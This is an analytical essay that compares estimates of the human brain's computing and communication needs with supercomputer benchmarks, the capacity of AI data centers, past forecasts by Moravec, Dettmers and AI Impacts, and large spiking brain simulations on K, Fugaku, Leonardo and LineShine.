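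A second test, HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient), also solves linear equations, but nearly all the coefficients are zero. This is typical of physical simulations, where each point in space affects only its neighbours. The machine does about one multiplication and one addition with each coefficient before it has to fetch another, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. LineShine leads this ranking too, but with only 22 petaflop/s, a hundredth of its Linpack score. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) also lists Fugaku, the Japanese machine in Carlsmith's study, which has a fifth of LineShine's Linpack speed but almost three-quarters of its HPCG speed.

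The third difference is numerical precision. Linpack requires 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number as 64 binary digits and is accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Scientists need that precision because rounding errors can build up over the millions of steps in a simulation. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and developers usually train them with 16 bits or fewer. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are much smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip, and shorter numbers also take less time to move.

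HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision version of Linpack, takes this into account. The machine does most of the calculation in low precision and then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced from first place on Linpack, leads with 16.7 exaflop/s, followed by Aurora with 11.6, Frontier with 11.4 and LineShine with 7.92. LineShine is only 3.6 times faster on this test than on Linpack, compared with more than nine times for El Capitan. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) attributes this to LineShine's design, which uses only general-purpose processors and no chips specialized for low-precision work. CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from Nvidia's AI chips, gains far more from low precision. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks it 21st on Linpack, with a sixteenth of LineShine's speed, but it is 24 times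 faster on the mixed-precision test than on Linpack and reaches two-fifths of LineShine's score.

The table shows how many brains LineShine equals on each test.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | HPCG | Linpack | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 220 | 22,000 | 79,000 |
| 10^15 | 22 | 2,200 | 7,900 |
| 10^17 | 0.22 | 22 | 79 |
| 10^18 | 0.022 | 2.2 | 7.9 |

Using LineShine's mixed-precision speed instead of its HPCG speed multiplies the number of brains it equals by 360. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, LineShine equals less than one brain on HPCG and 79 brains in mixed precision.

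The mixed test is probably the fairest in terms of precision. Moravec and Carlsmith both allow about one byte, or 8 bits, of storage per synapse, so 64-bit arithmetic is much more exact than their estimates require. Whether HPCG or Linpack is the better guide to data movement depends on the program. Current neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, as Linpack does. A simulation of individual neurons that fire rarely and send signals all over the brain would be closer to HPCG. Some researchers think a comparison with the brain should measure communication instead of arithmetic.

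### Machines missing from the list

The TOP500 list includes only machines whose owners run the test and submit a result. A company has little reason to do so, because the test takes the machine away from paying work and competitors can learn from the result how much hardware the company has. Governments can also choose not to submit results. LineShine was China's first new entry in three years, according to The Express Tribune (2026), and the experts it cites thought the result showed more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI. In the current top ten, only Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, belongs to a big AI cloud company.

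Machines missing from the TOP500 list now make up most of the world's AI hardware. *GPU Clusters*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that the private sector's share of AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. In May 2025 El Capitan, then first on the TOP500 list, had less than a quarter of the AI performance of Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI.

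Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) rates Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips at about 2.5 units each. Nvidia gives the H100's peak as just under 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026 can be roughly converted to FLOP/s.

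| Data center | Owner and main user | H100-equivalents | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, with OpenAI | 769,000 | 8 × 10^20 |

Colossus 2's theoretical peak is about 180 times LineShine's measured speed on the mixed-precision test. At a third of that peak, which OpenAI usually assumes for training, Colossus 2 would still be about 60 times as fast. Colossus 2's peak equals 1,500 to 15 million brains, depending on which of the four brain estimates used for LineShine is applied.

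These numbers are less certain than a Linpack score. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the power estimates in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It also warns that a site's owner may divide it among many users and jobs, so its total capacity isn't necessarily available to one program. Neither caveat is large enough to eliminate a 60-fold gap.

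The gap is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the top Linpack score took four years to double. Estimates of AI developers' hardware based on the TOP500 list will now be too low by a factor of tens or hundreds.

### Dettmers's case for a much later date

Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a 2015 blog post that forecasters had greatly underestimated the brain's computing power and overestimated the speed of supercomputers.

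Dettmers based his brain estimate on what happens inside a neuron. A neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, branching fibres that lead to the cell body. Experiments published in 2013 had shown that dendrites produce their own electrical spikes, and that these spikes help an animal to see. Dettmers concluded that a single neuron is comparable to a small convolutional network, which passes small grids of weights, called filters, over its input. This was then the standard kind of neural network for recognising images.

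Dettmers based the filter sizes mostly on anatomy. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells, tiny neurons in the cerebellum at the back of the brain. Each has about four dendrites with three branches each, and he allowed five time-steps for signals to accumulate, which gives a filter of 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 weights. He gave the far larger Purkinje cells, which number only about 100 million, filters of 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 weights. His estimate for the whole brain was 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which he called a lower bound because it leaves out learning, chemical signalling inside cells, changes in gene activity and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

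That averages about 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, roughly 10,000 times what the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs. It is within a factor of two of the figure Carlsmith later derived from Beniaguev's imitation of a cortical neuron, and Carlsmith's doubts about that figure apply here too.

Several of the inputs are also doubtful. Dettmers got the five time-steps by converting the time a person takes to recognise an object, 80 to 200 milliseconds, into video frames. But that time covers a long chain of neurons, so it is weak evidence of how long one cell collects its inputs. He also thought most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times per second, while AI Impacts' best guess is 0.1 to 2. And he assigned almost all of the brain's computation to the cerebellum, although neurologists have described people born without one who have trouble with movement and speech but can still reason and live fairly ordinary lives.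 A reader commenting on the post raised the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. If each operation erased even one bit, the brain would have to run within a factor of ten of that limit.

Dettmers measured supercomputers with the HPCG benchmark. Tianhe-2, which then held the top Linpack score, reached 0.58 petaflop/s on HPCG. He thought even this figure was too generous for neural networks, because chips that train a network together have to keep exchanging updated parameters. He wrote that a network would train more slowly on some supercomputers than on a desktop computer. Going from 0.58 × 10^15 to 1.075 × 10^21 takes about 21 doublings, so the date when supercomputers reach the higher figure depends on how long each doubling takes.

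| Dettmers's assumption | Time per doubling | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | About 1 year, judging by the date | 2037 |
| Average of the previous 60 years | 1.8 years | 2053 |
| Growth limited by network speed | 3 years | 2078 |

He considered the last of the three dates the most realistic and a date after 2100 quite possible, because chipmakers would reach physical limits around 2025 and electricity was already expensive. He concluded that a technological singularity, a runaway acceleration driven by machines smarter than people, was unlikely this century.

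Progress on his own test has been close to what he expected. The best HPCG score rose from 0.58 to 22 petaflop/s between 2015 and 2026, doubling about every two years. At that rate, supercomputers would reach his estimate for the brain around 2060.

He wrongly assumed that neural networks would run even less efficiently than HPCG. AI companies built clusters for this work, with fast links between chips, low-precision arithmetic and programs that exchange as little data as possible. The peak speed of Colossus 2 is already above 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s, eleven years before his earliest date. Running at a third of its peak, it would reach about half of his estimate. Even if every doubtful input is right, the brain estimate of one of the best-known sceptics no longer puts brain-scale hardware decades away.

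Dettmers had also rejected the idea that better algorithms could make up for less computing power, calling it "rather arrogant". He argued that evolution had optimized the brain under a strict energy budget, and that people who didn't understand how the brain learns had no grounds to expect to beat it. Chess is a narrow counterexample, since Stockfish played at Kasparov's level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computation. His argument is stronger for abilities that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine, such as vision and movement.

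### Who would pay for a brain-sized machine

Moravec thought supercomputers would reach the brain's speed long before anyone used them for AI. They cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for urgent scientific problems, so he saw no point in using one to imitate a single person when millions of people were available for much less. He argued that AI would make economic sense once hardware equal to a brain cost about $1,000.

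He was right about the machines he had in mind. The laboratories that own the highest-ranked TOP500 systems still use them largely for physics and engineering, and El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons. For years AI researchers also worked with cheap hardware, as he expected. AlexNet, for example, was trained on two graphics chips in 2012.

Then companies began buying supercomputers just for AI. In 2020 Microsoft announced one with 10,000 graphics chips that it had built for OpenAI. At the V100's price of about $10,000, the chips alone would have cost around $100 million. Each chip matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, at ten times the price he had set. By the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in AI data centers and their equipment was 1.4% of US GDP.

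Moravec compared the cost of a machine with the cost of one person, which left out two sources of income. A developer pays for training only once and can then run as many copies of the trained system as the hardware allows, for millions of customers. A system that writes code or answers questions well enough can also be worth paying for well before it matches a person at everything.

Moravec's price threshold has held up better than his prediction about who would buy the hardware. The largest AI data centers cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. If Colossus 2 cost $30 billion, its 15 million Moravec brains cost about $2,000 each, close to the $1,000 he named in 1998 after adjusting for inflation.

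## Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares brains with supercomputers by how fast they pass signals around, because very large computers often spend longer moving data than doing arithmetic on it. The unit is the traversed edge per second (TEPS), and a billion TEPS make one GTEPS. An edge is a connection between two points in a network, and traversing it means sending a signal along it. In a brain, the edges are synapses, and a signal crosses a synapse each time the neuron on its sending side fires.

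Communication gets harder as machines grow. Going from 10 processors to 20 doubles the arithmetic a machine can do, but linking every pair directly would take 190 links instead of 45. Designers therefore make processors share links, which get crowded. The brain also seems to devote a lot of its resources to communication. AI Impacts estimates that at least 10% of its energy goes on sending spikes along axons, the neurons' output fibres, and that axons make up a substantial part of its mass. AI Impacts suspects that communication is what limits the brain, but a 10% share of its energy doesn't prove this. If communication does limit the brain, it may also limit a computer that does the same work, though a machine with a different design could have a different bottleneck.

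Spikes are also easier to count than operations. They carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance signals, while nobody knows how many operations a neuron performs. Special-purpose chips like Deep Blue's can speed up a fixed calculation enormously, so forecasts based on general-purpose arithmetic are unreliable. AI Impacts expected custom hardware to help much less with communication, but had not investigated this.

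### The Graph500 test

Supercomputers get their TEPS scores from Graph500, a ranking that started in 2010 to complement the TOP500 list. According to *854.graph500_s*, a description of the test by the benchmarking organisation SPEC, Graph500's designers first developed the test to help the US Department of Defense buy computers for data-heavy tasks that the TOP500's arithmetic test didn't cover.

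The test program generates a large random graph, which is a set of points (nodes) joined by edges. It picks 64 starting nodes at random and runs a breadth-first search from each. The search visits all the neighbours of the starting node, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. For each node, the program records which neighbour the search came from. The score is the number of edges in the part of the graph the search covered, divided by the time the search took.

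Traversing a graph involves almost no arithmetic. A node's neighbours can be anywhere in the machine's memory, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data to arrive.

### The brain's score and its price

A brain can't run the test, so AI Impacts counted how many synapses carry a signal each second:

TEPS = synapses × average firings per second = (1.8 to 3.2) × 10^14 × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 × 10^14 to 6.4 × 10^14

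The top of the range is 36 times the bottom, mostly because firing rates are uncertain. In November 2014 the best machine on the Graph500 list was Sequoia, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, with 2.4 × 10^13 TEPS. That was slightly above the low end for a brain and about 1/27 of the high end.

AI Impacts valued the estimate partly because it was relatively independent of estimates based on computation, but only the computer side of the comparison is independent. The brain side multiplies the number of synapses by firing rate, which is also the first step of Carlsmith's synapse-counting method, so a mistake in either number would affect both estimates equally.

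For the price, AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* starts from Sequoia, which cost about $250 million. Spread over five years, that is $5,704 an hour, and electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $394:

$6,098 per hour ÷ 23,751 GTEPS = $0.26 per GTEPS per hour

The brain's 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS would therefore cost about $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. (One sentence in *The cost of TEPS* gives $0.26 as the price of "a TEPS", but the calculation is for a billion of them. Taken literally, the slip would raise the price of a brain to trillions of dollars an hour.)

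The price of a GTEPS depends on the machine. Among the five supercomputers for which AI Impacts found prices, it ranged from $0.09 to $4.75 an hour. The most expensive, Tianhe-2, had used only 6% of its processor cores in the test, and correcting for idle cores narrows the range to between $0.09 and $1.13. AI Impacts chose Sequoia because its owner had stated the price and had used the whole machine. An iPad 3 also works out to $0.26 per GTEPS per hour, although matching even the low estimate for a brain would take about 600,000 of them.

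AI Impacts then asked when this hardware would cost less than $100 an hour, which it took as the wage of a human competitor. Graph500 was too new to show a trend in prices, so AI Impacts borrowed one from arithmetic. The top eight machines all managed about 1 to 2 GTEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s on Linpack, and the FLOP/s that a dollar buys had grown tenfold roughly every four years. If TEPS followed, the price would have to fall by a factor of 47 from the low end and 1,700 from the high end:

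4 × log10(47) = 6.7 years, and 4 × log10(1,700) = 12.9 years

AI Impacts gives the forecast as seven to thirteen years in one place and seven to fourteen in another. Counted from the November 2014 list, the wider range runs from late 2021 to late 2028.

### How the forecast has done

Supercomputers have moved well into the brain's range since then. The table divides each machine's score by the two ends of the range.

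| Machine and date | GTEPS | Brains at the low end | Brains at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia, November 2014 | 23,751 | 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Fugaku, June 2020 | 70,980 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| eos-dfw, June 2025 | 126,815 | 7.0 | 0.20 |
| Fugaku, June 2025 | 204,068 | 11 | 0.32 |
| eos-dfw, November 2025 | 410,000 | 23 | 0.64 |

The record belongs to eos-dfw, a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips in a commercial data center in Dallas. It still led in June 2026, with LineShine second and Fugaku third, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary of supercomputer rankings from Japan's science ministry (MEXT).

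Some of this progress came from software. Fugaku reached 70,980 GTEPS when it first topped the ranking (Graph500, 2020), and nearly three times that by the time RIKEN, the Japanese institute that runs it, announced its eleventh win in a row (RIKEN, 2025). The Dallas cluster improved even faster. Its June 2025 entry on the Graph500 list used 4,096 chips, in 512 servers of eight, and reached 31 GTEPS per chip. For the November record, Nvidia used 8,192 chips and reached 50 GTEPS per chip. Its engineers had rewritten the search so that the graphics chips exchange messages without going through the servers' ordinary processors.

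Prices have fallen much less than AI Impacts expected. At 50 GTEPS per chip, matching a brain would take 360 to 12,800 H100s. If each rents for about $2 an hour, the total is $720 to $25,600 an hour. A GTEPS then costs $0.04 an hour, about a sixth of its price on Sequoia. The forecast trend would have cut the price by a factor of about 560 over those eleven years. To match it, an H100 would now have to rent for around 2 cents an hour.

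A rental price includes profit, staff and buildings, which AI Impacts left out, so comparing its forecast with $2 is a little unfair. But even without those costs, and with free electricity, the low estimate would cost $100 an hour only if each chip, with its share of the servers and network, cost about $12,000. An H100 alone has typically sold for at least twice that, so the early end of the forecast has failed. For the late end to come true, the price of the high estimate would have to fall about 250-fold by the end of 2028.

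The borrowed trend was the weak point, because much of the gain in arithmetic per dollar since 2014 has come from low-precision circuits, which graph searches hardly use. An H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit.

The ratio between TEPS and Linpack speed hasn't stayed constant either. The median in 2014 was 1.9 GTEPS per 10^12 FLOP/s, but Fugaku's ratio is now 0.46 and Frontier's is only 0.02. As with Deep Blue and Stockfish, the estimate for the brain therefore depends on which machine is used to convert its TEPS into FLOP/s. The 2014 median gives 9 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, while Frontier's ratio gives 8 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^19.

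### Is a spike like a traversed edge?

The comparison assumes that a spike carries about as much information as the message a computer sends along an edge. A spike could carry more, because its exact timing may matter. One of the people behind the AI Impacts estimate expected timing to make a difference of less than a factor of two, since doubling the number of possible times adds only one bit. A rough count supports this. Identifying which of 10^11 neurons has fired takes 37 bits, and recording when it fired within a given second, to the nearest millisecond, takes another 10. Timing to the nearest microsecond would take 20 bits instead of 10, which is still well short of doubling the message.

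A bigger problem is that a computer can score for edges it never traverses. Once a search has reached most of the graph, a fast program switches to working from the nodes it hasn't reached. It checks each one's neighbours until it finds one the search has already visited, then skips the rest, but the skipped edges still count towards the score. Several entries on Graph500's June 2025 list name this shortcut. A brain simulation can't use it, because a spike has to reach every synapse it is meant for. A machine's TEPS score may therefore overstate, by a large factor, how many spikes it could deliver.

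A simulation would have its own shortcut, though. A neuron sends the same signal to thousands of synapses, so the machine can send one copy to each chip and distribute it from there. How much this reduces communication between chips depends on how many of the receiving neurons share a chip.

### Signals inside neurons

AI Impacts counted only signals between neurons. This is reasonable for long-distance communication, since almost no other signals in the brain travel both fast and far. Signals within a neuron travel short distances, and a computer could handle them on a single chip without adding traffic to its network.

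Simulating a neuron's internal signals could still require a lot of memory traffic on the chip. On AI Impacts' figures, an average neuron receives 180 to 6,400 signals a second. If reproducing its response to them takes something like Beniaguev's seven-layer network, the chip has to keep fetching that network's parameters, and the traffic between neurons would be a small part of the total. But if a neuron does little more than add up its inputs, leaving out its internal signals hardly matters.

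### The shape of the graph

Each node in Graph500's random graphs has 32 edges on average, while each neuron in the brain has 3,600 to 6,400 synapses, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. AI Impacts argues that this difference matters little because the time a breadth-first search takes depends mainly on the total number of edges. Ten linked nodes with ten edges each are much like one node with about ninety. Random graphs should also be harder to handle than the brain's network, because many of the brain's connections are local and a computer could keep nearby neurons on the same chip.

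But the size of the graph matters a great deal. Tianhe-HNU, a single Chinese server, scores 1,845 GTEPS, almost as much as Tianhe-2 got from 8,192 servers. But Tianhe-HNU searched a graph with 67 million nodes and about a billion edges, a thousandth the size of Tianhe-2's. Ten such servers would together match the low estimate for a brain, though the brain has at least 170,000 times as many connections as Tianhe-HNU's graph.

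The record-holders pass this test more easily. Nvidia's graph had 35 trillion edges, a ninth to a fifth of the number of synapses in the brain. Fugaku's had about 140 trillion, close to AI Impacts' low estimate of 180 trillion synapses. Fugaku's lower score may therefore be the better evidence for a comparison with the brain.

### What a brain-level score would mean

AI Impacts suggests treating the brain's TEPS as a lower bound on the communication needed to simulate a brain in enough detail to include its connections and firing. A machine well below that figure could run such a simulation only more slowly than the brain itself. A machine above it might have a fast enough network, but it would still need enough arithmetic capacity to simulate what happens inside the neurons. It would also need a map of the connections and the strength of each synapse, which nobody has for a human brain.

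The bound doesn't apply to AI that works in some other way. AI Impacts expected communication to become a very large bottleneck as neural networks spread over thousands of machines, and communication is now a major concern for the companies that train them. But the chips training these networks mostly exchange large, regular blocks of numbers, which a computer network handles far more efficiently than scattered messages about single edges. A system that reached human-level ability this way might need far fewer TEPS than a brain.

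## Simulations of brains on supercomputers

Neuroscientists also run models of neurons on supercomputers to see how large a network a machine can hold and how fast the network runs. This is a more direct way to estimate the hardware needed than dividing a benchmark score by a brain estimate. If a machine of known speed simulates a known share of a brain, multiplication gives the computing speed needed to simulate a whole brain in real time.

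The largest simulations use very simple neurons. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, each neuron is just a voltage that moves up or down when spikes arrive, drifts back to a resting value in between, and resets when the neuron fires. At each small time-step, the program updates every neuron, works out which ones fired, and delivers their spikes to the receiving neurons after a delay that depends on the connection.

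### From K to LineShine

The best-known run took place on the Japanese supercomputer K. RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes how a team led by Markus Diesmann, of the Jülich research centre in Germany, used 82,944 processors to simulate 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses. The network had about 2% as many neurons as the human brain, and K took 40 minutes to simulate one second of its activity. The team connected the neurons at random. Their aim was to test K and their simulation program, NEST. According to RIKEN, the run was "not supposed to provide new insight into the brain".

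A 2025 simulation on K's successor, Fugaku, covered far fewer neurons in far more detail. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a model of the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The model divides each neuron's branches into many compartments and calculates the voltage and the flow of ions in each. Dueweke doesn't give the simulation's speed relative to a living cortex.

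Diesmann's group has moved to graphics chips. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) describe a way for each chip to build its own part of a network without exchanging messages with the others. They ran a random network of 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 chips of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. They also ran a more realistic model, with 4.13 million neurons, of 32 areas of the macaque cortex involved in vision. Simulating one second of activity in this model took about 15 seconds on 32 V100 chips.

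The operator of Leonardo doesn't allow larger runs, so Golosio and colleagues used small tests to estimate how large a network the whole machine could hold. They had four chips build the shares they would hold in a much larger network, then measured the memory and time this took. No neurons fired in these tests. They estimate that all of Leonardo could hold 35 trillion synapses, about a tenth of the number in the human cortex. They project that JUPITER, a newer and larger machine at Jülich, could reach 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses, roughly the size of the whole human cortex.

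In January 2026, Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that Diesmann's team was planning a simulation on JUPITER at the scale of the human brain. The run doesn't seem to have taken place yet. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, from June 2026, describes four projects, which include brain mapping but no brain simulation. This is weak evidence, since a supplier's showcase may omit other work on the machine.

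In *CerebroSim*, a Chinese team (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the 22,680 nodes, or separate computers, that make up LineShine. They used brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of the brain and the strength of the links between blocks. The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses never change strength because the team thought too little was known about learning to model it across a whole brain. An earlier Chinese model, the Digital Brain, simulated the same number of neurons in 2024 with about half as many synapses, but Golosio and colleagues point out that it stored no information about individual synapses.

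| Network | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 2013 | K | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Run |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Run |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 32 graphics chips | 4.13 million | 24 billion | Run |
| Random network, 2025 | 1,024 chips of Leonardo | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Run |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | Almost 10 million | 26 billion | Run |
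| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Run |
| Random network | All of Leonardo | 3.1 billion | 35 trillion | Estimated |
| Network the size of the human cortex | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Projected |

Diesmann had predicted this in 2013. He reasoned that if K could hold 1% of the brain's network, machines capable of 10^18 FLOP/s could hold all of it, and he hoped to see them within a decade. Frontier passed that speed in 2022, and the LineShine run followed four years later.

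### A million times too much

K's run looks like an easy way to get a brain estimate. The machine's Linpack speed was 10,510 teraflop/s, according to Dice's *supercomputer launches worlds largest neuronal network simulation* (2013), or about 10^16 FLOP/s. A whole brain has 50 times as many neurons, and K ran 2,400 times slower than life:

10^16 FLOP/s × 50 × 2,400 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

This is about a million times the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. It is also close to Dettmers's estimate of 1.075 × 10^21, but only by coincidence. Dettmers assumed that neurons are very complicated, whereas the simulation on K used almost the simplest neuron models possible.

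Most of the gap disappears once one asks how much arithmetic the simulation needed. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, put the cost of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron at 4 to 40 FLOP per millisecond. Even at 40, one second of activity in 1.73 billion neurons takes only 7 × 10^13 FLOP, which K could do in under a hundredth of a second. The synapses need more. Suppose each neuron fires ten times a second, slightly more than in the random network on Leonardo, and each spike costs 100 FLOP at every synapse, the top of Carlsmith's range:

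10.4 × 10^12 synapses × 10 firings × 100 FLOP = 10^16 FLOP

K could do that in one second at its Linpack speed, but the run took 2,400 seconds. By this estimate, over 99.9% of the machine's arithmetic capacity was not used to simulate neurons or synapses. Without the slowdown, the estimate for a whole brain falls to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Assuming one firing per second instead of ten lowers it further to 5 × 10^16, which is within Carlsmith's range.

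The macaque model gives nearly the same inflated estimate as K. Thirty-two V100s at 10^14 FLOP/s each, multiplied by 15 for the slowdown and by about 21,000 for the missing neurons, come to 10^21 FLOP/s. But the V100 reaches 10^14 only when it multiplies large matrices of low-precision numbers, and a spiking simulation does little of that. The two estimates agree because both count arithmetic that the chips never did as part of what the brain needs.

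For LineShine, Feng and colleagues measured a sustained rate of 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of the theoretical peak of the nodes the program used. The calculation took about 49 minutes, or some 7 × 10^19 FLOP, but they don't say how much brain activity it simulated. If it simulated one second, running this model of the brain in real time would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and if it simulated a minute, about 10^18 FLOP/s.

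### Where the time goes

Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the connections between chips, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains. Memory limits the size of the network. The simulation on the K computer needed about a petabyte of memory, or roughly 100 bytes per synapse. The LineShine model fits on 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, or at most 27 bytes per synapse.

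Part of that saving is possible only because the model is so simple. K's program set aside 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire), and it had to allow for synapses that change as the network learns, whereas LineShine's are fixed. Feng and colleagues also developed a way to avoid storing synapses. Their program picks each neuron's connections with a random-number generator, then regenerates them whenever the neuron fires by starting the generator from the same point. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the usual amount. Regenerating connections wouldn't work for a brain that had learned anything, because its connections would no longer follow from a formula.

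Communication limits the speed because spikes travel between nodes in tiny messages. In the LineShine simulation, the average message is 357 bytes, while the network links work best with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Feng and colleagues bundle messages going the same way. They also use the delays in the brain's wiring, so a spike due to arrive 50 time-steps from now can travel whenever the network has room, while the processors do other work. These changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication software.

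Simulations of neurons can run faster than real time. *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of work on one widely used model of less than a square millimetre of cortex, cites a system built for such networks that ran the model 20 times faster than real time. Diesmann says in EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* that competition over the same model cut its energy use a hundredfold in five years. But a whole brain would be harder to speed up, because its spikes would have farther to travel.

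### Levels of detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain closely enough that the copy works like the original. They didn't know how much detail a copy would need, so they listed levels of detail and estimated the computation for each. They estimated that simulating a simple model neuron requires about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron 1.2 million.

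The table also includes figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, each multiplied by 10^11 neurons. The Izhikevich model in the third row uses a second variable alongside the voltage, so the neuron can fire in bursts and other realistic patterns. The estimates in the rows with compartments assume that each compartment needs as much computation as a complete Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for all neurons |
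|---|---|---|
| Simple model, Sandberg and Bostrom | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4,000 to 40,000 | 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich, at low accuracy | 10,000 to 40,000 | 10^15 to 4 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, Sandberg and Bostrom | 1.2 million | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6 million | 6 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 |

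Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a whole brain at the level of spiking neurons takes about 10^18 FLOP/s, a figure forecasters have also used to estimate training compute. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons account for about an eighth of this, which leaves a wide margin for synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for other levels of detail range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that tracks groups of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

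K's simple neurons belong near the top of the table, yet the extrapolation from its run gives a higher number than 1,000 compartments per neuron would. The mouse cortex on Fugaku shows what detail costs in practice. Feng and colleagues quote an estimated speed of 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for that run, or about 800 million FLOP/s for each neuron. LineShine spent about 280,000 on each of its neurons, nearly 3,000 times less. (The two simulations may have run at different speeds relative to life, so the cost per second of brain activity could differ by more or less than that.)

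Researchers don't yet know what level of detail a brain simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments per neuron are thought to be enough for many purposes, though some models have thousands. They also list features that most simulations omit but that might be necessary, such as the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once and the brain's non-neuronal cells. To find out which details matter, they recommend studying worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can measure almost everything and then remove details from a model until it stops behaving like the animal.

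There are also practical reasons to leave detail out. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a 2026 review, warns that large spiking models are hard to fit to an individual brain or to run repeatedly with different settings. It recommends simplified descriptions that keep enough biology to answer a particular question.

### A brain's size without its abilities

None of the large networks can do what a brain of the same size does. K's network had as many neurons as a couple of dozen mice, but it couldn't do even a simple task like finding its way out of a box. Feng and colleagues tried to reproduce a brain at rest, both healthy and with epilepsy. Their plot of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch shows steadier firing in the healthy version. The network has no eyes or ears and no task. We can't use the computing power needed to imitate brain tissue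 in such a run to estimate how much intelligence would need.

A brain's abilities depend heavily on which neurons connect to which, and how strongly. Researchers have mapped the connections among the fruit fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, and a leaky integrate-and-fire model built on that map reproduces the known behaviour of some of the fly's circuits. At 4,000 to 40,000 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the neurons takes at most about 6 × 10^9 FLOP/s, less than a millionth of K's speed. The model is still far from a working fly, but its real wiring diagram brings it closer to doing something a brain does than K's network, which had 12,000 times as many neurons.

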